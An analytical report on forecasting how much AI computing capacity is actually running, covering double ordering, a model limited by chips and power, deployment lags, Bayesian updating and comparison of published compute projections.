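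Such deals make orders less reliable as a sign of outside demand, but they are too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. Its entire $10 billion investment in Anthropic would be about 9% of one quarter's data centre revenue. The hyperscalers, which buy more than half of its chips, pay mostly with profits from other businesses, so their ability to pay doesn't show that AI users will cover the cost.

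### Double ordering and Cisco's write-down

Double ordering is dangerous for a supplier because the extra orders disappear all at once. Suppose ten customers each need 100 chips but expect to receive only half of what they order, so each orders 200. The supplier receives orders for 2,000 chips and expands to meet them. When deliveries speed up, each customer gets its 100 chips and cancels the rest, leaving the supplier with parts for the 1,000 cancelled chips.

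Something like this happened to Cisco, the largest maker of internet networking equipment, in 2000 and 2001. Parts were scarce and deliveries were slow, so some customers placed the same order with more than one distributor. Cisco committed to buying large quantities of parts from its suppliers. Then telecoms companies and internet startups ran short of money. Cisco's quarterly revenue fell 30%, from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion, and in spring 2001 it wrote down $2.25 billion of excess inventory.

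The write-down led Mor Armony and Erica Plambeck to model the problem in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (2005). When both distributors in their model are out of stock, customers order from both and cancel one order when the other arrives. A manufacturer that doesn't know about the duplicates overestimates both how much customers want and how readily they give up waiting, and in the long run it builds too much capacity.

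Nvidia has committed to spend far more with its suppliers than Cisco did. Cisco's charge equaled a third of its revenue in the previous quarter. A third of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter would be about $39 billion, a tenth of the $390 billion it has committed to spend.

In other ways the comparison is weak. Nvidia can ask its few largest customers about their plans, whereas Cisco had to guess what was behind its distributors' orders. The rental market also gives outsiders a direct measure of whether anyone wants to use the equipment. Many of Cisco's customers were young companies that soon went bankrupt, while the hyperscalers are among the most profitable companies in the world. (The AI labs behind much of their backlog are not.)

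Take-or-pay contracts also change the signs of excess ordering. Cisco's customers could cancel their orders, but an AI startup that has reserved too much capacity under a take-or-pay contract has to keep paying, so it will try to rent the chips to someone else. A forecaster who watches only for cancellations could miss the excess.

There are now signs of excess capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, published in December 2026, cites brokers who say that some AI startups overcommitted and are quietly looking for others to take their servers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before it was published. Neither report establishes how many chips are involved, and according to TMTPost's figures, B200s still cost far more in November than in May.

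The cancellations so far look more like what happens in a shortage. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, Microsoft took the neighbouring site. Given this, the rationing and the high prices for short contracts, the best explanation for most orders up to October 2026 is that customers are waiting for the capacity. Orders for research and for capacity years ahead are closer to stockpiling, because they depend on revenue that hasn't arrived. Double ordering probably explains some of the startups' commitments, but there is little evidence that it explains the hyperscalers' orders.

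Rental prices could fall a long way without meaning that companies had bought too many chips. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building a data centre, spread over five years, at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year. On the same assumptions as the table, that is $2.40 to $3.20 per GB300-hour before electricity and staff, and $3.00 to $4.00 if customers rent the chips only 80% of the time. A fall in B200 rents from $6.94 to $5 would mean the shortage was easing. If rents stayed below $3 while companies were still moving chips out of warehouses, many owners would be losing money on chips they had installed.

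## Turning the evidence into a forecast of running compute

A chip can run only when its owner has powered data centre space for it. A forecast of running compute therefore needs estimates of both chips and powered space, and the scarcer of the two limits how fast running compute can grow.

### A model with two limits

In each quarter,

chips installed = the smaller of (chips on hand) and (new power ÷ power per chip)

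Chips on hand are those left in storage from the previous quarter plus new deliveries. Any that the owner can't install stay in storage for the next quarter. New power means the capacity a forecaster expects after allowing for delays and cancellations, not the announced figure. For simplicity, the model treats a chip as running once it is installed.

Suppose a company has 500,000 chips in storage, receives 300,000 more each quarter and needs 2 kilowatts of power for each chip. The table compares adding 400 megawatts of new power each quarter with adding 800 megawatts.

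| Quarter | Installed with 400 MW | Left in storage | Installed with 800 MW | Left in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 900,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 | 300,000 | 0 |

With 400 megawatts, the company has 800,000 more chips running after four quarters and 900,000 in storage. A forecast based on deliveries alone would have been 1,200,000, which is 50% too high. With 800 megawatts, 1,600,000 more chips are running after four quarters, and the same forecast is 25% too low because the company has been using up its stock. In the sixth quarter the company runs out of spare chips, and 200 megawatts of new power can't be used until the next delivery.

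Amazon's stored racks could therefore mean slow growth now and unusually fast growth later, if the power arrives.

The 2 kilowatts per chip is IT power. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply 2.1 kilowatts for each GB200 and 2.2 for each GB300. If the 400 megawatts were facility power, and facility power were 1.3 times IT power, the company could install only about 154,000 chips a quarter.

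The model works best when applied to one company at a time. If one company has 300,000 chips but no power, and another has power for 300,000 chips but no chips, an industry-wide model would count all the chips as installed, even though none would run unless the two companies made a deal. Such deals are common (Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds), but they take time, so an industry-wide forecast will be somewhat too high.

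### How chip sales can fall while use grows

In the 400-megawatt example, the company ends the year with enough stored chips for four and a half quarters of installation. It would probably decide to order fewer. The number it needs is

orders = chips installed + change in stock

Suppose the buyer wants to cut its stock of stored chips from 900,000 to 200,000 over the next year while still installing 200,000 a quarter. It will take 700,000 of the year's 800,000 installed chips from storage, so it needs only 100,000 new ones, or 25,000 a quarter. Its orders fall by 92%, but the number of chips it has running grows as fast as before.

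Even if the company only wanted to stop the stock from growing, it would cut its orders by a third, to 200,000 a quarter. Once it had reached its target of 200,000 stored chips, its orders would rise eightfold, from 25,000 back to 200,000 a quarter. A vendor would see orders crash and then recover, even though people's use of AI had not changed.

A fall in chip sales is therefore weak evidence that use is falling, especially when buyers are known to hold large stocks of chips. If sales fall while rental prices stay high and sites fill up as soon as they get electricity, buyers are probably running down their stocks. If rental prices are falling too and powered sites stand empty, a lack of customers is the more likely cause.

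Epoch AI uses the same feedback to infer from chip sales whether power was short. A lasting power shortage will eventually reduce chip sales, so healthy sales growth suggests there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past. Epoch AI acknowledges that customers may, for a while, buy chips they can't install in order to secure their supply. The company in the example did this for a full year, buying 50% more chips than it could install, with no sign of trouble in its orders. Strong sales are therefore good evidence against a bottleneck lasting years, but not against one lasting a few quarters.

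### What a lengthening lag does to growth

A constant deployment lag only delays running compute, but a lengthening one also slows its growth. Suppose the newest chips now running arrived six months ago, and a year from now the newest ones will have arrived eight months earlier. Over those 12 months, the delivery date of the newest running chips moves forward by only ten. Running compute therefore gets only ten months' worth of growth. If total deliveries grow *g*-fold a year and the lag lengthens by *c* months a year,

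growth in running compute = g^((12 − c)/12)

At 3.3-fold a year and two extra months of lag, that is 3.3^(10/12), or about 2.7-fold.

| Change in the lag each year | Running compute, if deliveries grow 3.3-fold | Running compute, if deliveries grow 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months shorter | 4.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| No change | 3.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2 months longer | 2.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4 months longer | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
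| 6 months longer | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |

The lag can also shorten. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it, and by late 2025 it was doing so "within weeks". Overheating in early 2025 held up many GB200 racks for months after delivery, but Epoch AI knows of no similar problem with the GB300. Because Rubin is new, a forecaster should allow for a similar problem with it.

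Epoch AI assumes a lag of 1.5 to 6 months, with a median of about 3. That is a little shorter than the 3 to 9 months that fits the reports on stored chips.

Using one lag for every chip also causes an error when lags vary, usually by making the running share look too low. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. If total deliveries grow 2.6-fold a year, 59% of the delivered computing power is running. A forecaster who applied the typical one-year wait to every chip would estimate 38%, and one who used the average wait of eight months would estimate 53%.

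### Running compute at the end of 2027

The model can also test whether the world's chips will have enough power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if the lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two quarters.

If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, vendors will have delivered 52 million by the end of 2026 and 135 million by the end of 2027. With a constant three-month lag, the number running would rise from 41 million to 106 million during 2027.

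A GB300 uses about 0.88 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that computing per watt in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. If chips installed in 2027 improve on the GB300 by that much, the 65 million extra H100-equivalents will need 0.65 kilowatts each, or 43 gigawatts in total. The earlier estimate for all the AI compute now running was about 33 gigawatts, so the industry would have to connect more in one year than it has connected so far.

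Paying for 43 gigawatts would also take about $1.6 trillion at Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. AI capital spending in 2026 was approaching $1 trillion a year.

The table shows the effect of less power. The top row is based on the 50% growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres in 2025, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

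| New IT power in 2027 | Running at the end of 2027 | Growth in the year | Delivered but not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 GW (capacity grows 50%) | 67 million | 1.6-fold | 68 million |
| 33 GW (capacity doubles) | 91 million | 2.2-fold | 44 million |
| 43 GW (lag stays at three months) | 106 million | 2.6-fold | 29 million |

The top row is probably too low. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The two companies alone would then add about 8 gigawatts in 2026. OpenAI also expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

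The bottom row looks too high, because most of the sites it needs would have to be well under way already. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, and SemiAnalysis dates the speculative projects in the US queue to 2028 or later. A doubling of capacity is a reasonable central guess, and it would mean that running compute grows more slowly than chip deliveries in 2027.

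Buyers wouldn't keep ordering at the same pace if they couldn't run half of their chips, so chip sales would also fall sharply in the top row's scenario. The number of running chips would barely change, because even if deliveries in 2027 were half as large as the trend suggests, there would still be twice as many chips on hand as 17 gigawatts could support.

### Putting ranges on the inputs

A forecaster should put most effort into estimating whichever limit determines how many chips can run. In the 400-megawatt example, that limit is power, so raising deliveries from 300,000 to 350,000 chips a quarter adds 200,000 chips to storage over the year and none to the total running. An error in the estimate of new power matters far more. Most of Epoch AI's figures for individual sites are covered by a margin of a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If the estimate of new power could be wrong by that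 much every quarter, the number of newly running chips could be anywhere from about 570,000 to 1,120,000, instead of 800,000.

When the limits set by chip supply and power are close together, taking the smaller of their central estimates gives a forecast that is too high. Suppose a company with no stored chips has an even chance of receiving 200,000 or 400,000 chips and, independently, an even chance of having power for 200,000 or 400,000. Each limit averages 300,000, so the forecast is 300,000. But the company can install 400,000 chips only if both limits are 400,000, which happens a quarter of the time, so it installs 250,000 on average. Monte Carlo sampling avoids this error if the model takes the smaller limit in each draw and then averages the results.

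Sampling every input independently can make the final range too narrow. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2024 from press reports of its cloud spending in 2024 and 2025. Both figures came from The Information, so a mistake about what counts as "spending" in one probably affects the other. Epoch AI therefore sampled them with a correlation of 0.5.

The model should also include uncertainty about what a reported number means. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025 but did not specify whether this was IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assigned a 90% chance to IT power and 10% to facility power, and in the second case divided the figure by a ratio of 1.1 to 1.7 to convert it to IT power. This is better than slightly widening a single range in both directions, because the figure is either one or the other.

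The two-limit model already includes a delay, because chips go unused whenever power is short. Multiplying its result by a separate estimate of the share of chips that are running would count that delay twice.

### Counting each source once

Two estimates that agree provide extra evidence only if they could have disagreed. Epoch AI estimated from gigawatts that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and a separate estimate from cloud spending and rental prices came to 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, so the close match a year later wasn't guaranteed.

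Other comparisons are circular. Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips each hyperscaler owns by dividing up Nvidia's own revenue, so adding up the owners' chips can't confirm the sales count. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) originally based its estimate of Amazon's Trainium chips on the data centres where Amazon runs them, so comparing that "sales" estimate with the same data centres couldn't have shown how many chips were in storage.

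The 33-gigawatt estimate above has a similar weakness, because it relies on a coverage figure that Epoch AI derived from chip sales. If the sales estimates are too high, the global power estimate will be too high too, and the two will still seem to agree.

Epoch AI estimates that 74% of the AI chips Meta owned at the end of 2025 were running, with a range of 62% to 91%. It has no count of Meta's running chips. According to its documentation, it applies assumed deployment lags to Meta's purchases to estimate working capacity, so the 74% depends on those lags and can't be used to test them.

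### Updating on a new report

When a new report comes out, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each explanation for the orders (waiting customers, stockpiling or double ordering). The forecaster estimates how likely the report would be under each explanation, multiplies that likelihood by the explanation's previous probability, and scales the results to add up to 100%.

In December, The Information reported that some AI startups were trying to rent out servers they didn't need. The table shows how this report changes the probability that each explanation accounts for most of the startups' orders. The starting probabilities and likelihoods are judgements, and readers may prefer others.

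| Main explanation | Before | Chance of such a report | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are waiting | 60% | 30% | 0.180 | 44% |
| Stockpiling | 30% | 45% | 0.135 | 33% |
| Double ordering | 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 22% |

Even in a real shortage, a few startups will overestimate their needs and a reporter will find some of them, so the first row gives such a report a 30% chance. If most startups had ordered twice, it would be surprising if no one reported it. The report more than doubles the probability of double ordering, but waiting customers remain the most likely explanation.

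If another outlet repeats the story after talking to the same brokers, the probabilities should hardly move, because it would probably have done so whatever the reason for the orders. A forecaster who treated the repeat as new evidence and applied the same likelihoods again would put double ordering at 41% and waiting customers at 28%, wrongly reversing the conclusion.

The update also applies only to startups. A startup would be nearly equally likely to have spare servers whichever of the three reasons explained hyperscalers' orders, so finding spare servers at a startup would change the probabilities for those orders very little.

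### Three questions that public data can settle

On the trend above, the world will have 135 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2027 if we count all chips sold, and perhaps 91 million if we count only those running. A good forecasting question therefore specifies the stage being counted, the source and the date on which someone will check.

**Sold.** *In the version of Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database available on 1 October 2027, will the H100-equivalents sold in the second quarter of 2027 be at least 2.5 times those sold in the second quarter of 2026, counting only chip designers with data for both quarters?*

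The database tracks chips that are "delivered and ready for installation or use", so it includes chips stored in warehouses. The sales data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* were last updated on 24 November 2026, and revisions can be large, as with Amazon's Trainium2. Taking both quarters from the same version of the data prevents a revision from determining the answer. The recent trend is 2.5-fold growth a year, so the starting odds are close to even.

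**Installed.** *What nameplate compute capacity, in gigawatts, will SpaceX report for its AI data centres as of 30 June 2027? The question is void if SpaceX publishes no figure by 30 September 2027.*

Hardly any company regularly publishes a count of installed chips. SpaceX reported a nameplate capacity of 1.0 gigawatts for 31 March 2026, and may well report its capacity again now that it is a public company. Nameplate capacity normally means the power that equipment is rated to draw, so the figure would include racks that are idle or under test, but it shouldn't include chips in storage or planned buildings. It also includes capacity that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google.

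**Running.** *According to Epoch AI's AI data centres database on 31 March 2028, did any single site have at least 3 million H100-equivalents in operation on 31 December 2027? The date must rest on a company statement or on imagery of the site, not only on an assumed construction time.*

The last condition matters because the database can show a building as operating when its estimated date arrives, as it did at Abilene. The three-month wait gives Epoch AI time to find late evidence. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued from 1.5 million in early November 2026, the record would reach about 6 million by the end of 2027. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have only 3.7 million by January 2028, and a delay of a few months could keep it below 3 million at the deadline. The site-by-site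 forecast deserves more weight than the trend because a site on course for 6 million by then would already be under construction.

Subtracting the three answers from one another won't give the number of stored chips, because one covers the whole industry, another a single company and the third a single site.

The choice of unit also affects the forecast. *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, so a question about H100-equivalents would miss much of that improvement.

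### How published projections treat the lag

Some projections start from chip production. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025) projected the supply of AI chips for the AI 2027 scenario. Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe, extends the approach to 2031 in its own *Compute Forecast*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending. The IEA projects electricity use, while Pilz and colleagues extrapolate the size of the largest AI supercomputers.

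| Projection | What it counts | Growth | Treatment of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | All chips produced to date | 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027 | None; treats produced chips as available |
| Europe 2031 | Chip supply, in gigawatts | Slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031 | None stated |
| Epoch AI | Chips sold each quarter since 2022 | 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) | States that it tracks sales, not deployments |
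| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | OpenAI's spending on compute | Slows from about 2028 | Mostly avoids it, since OpenAI rents its chips |
| Pilz and colleagues | The largest systems, from their first day of operation | 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 | Already included |
| IEA | Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | Triples from 2025 to 2030 | Already included |

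Dean's forecast has held up well as a count of chips produced. It gave 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million sold. It reaches 100 million at the end of 2027, but with a lag of three to nine months, only 54 million to 82 million of those would be running. Dean estimates that the chips will need 62 gigawatts in 2027, but calculates this from the number of chips, so the forecast doesn't account for a power shortage.

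Pilz and colleagues avoid the lag by dating each system from when it began operating, but their data cover only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and their growth rate is for the largest systems rather than total capacity. They expect power to be the main constraint on further growth and the leading system to need 9 gigawatts by 2030.

The widest disagreement is between forecasts of chip supply and forecasts of electricity use. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031. If that compute drew 60% of its full power on average, it would use about 1,900 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA's central projection for all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, is 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 1,000 in its more recent outlook. The one-year difference between the forecast dates can't explain a twofold gap. Either the IEA underestimates how much electricity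 will reach data centres, or Europe 2031 forecasts more chips than data centres will be able to power, in which case buyers would stop ordering them long before 2031.

The tripling the IEA projects over five years is about 1.25-fold growth a year. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, running compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, well below today's growth in deliveries. The IEA says growth could be higher in the longer term, as investment relieves the bottlenecks in electrical equipment and chip manufacturing.

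Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 1.5-fold in 2025, which by the same conversion implies that running compute about doubled. Epoch AI estimates that total compute sold roughly tripled that year. If a longer lag explained the whole difference, the lag would have grown by more than four months that year. But new Blackwell chips probably improved efficiency by more than the historical average, and many AI chips are in data centres that the IEA may not class as AI-focused. The lag may have grown in 2025, but these figures are too rough to show by how much.
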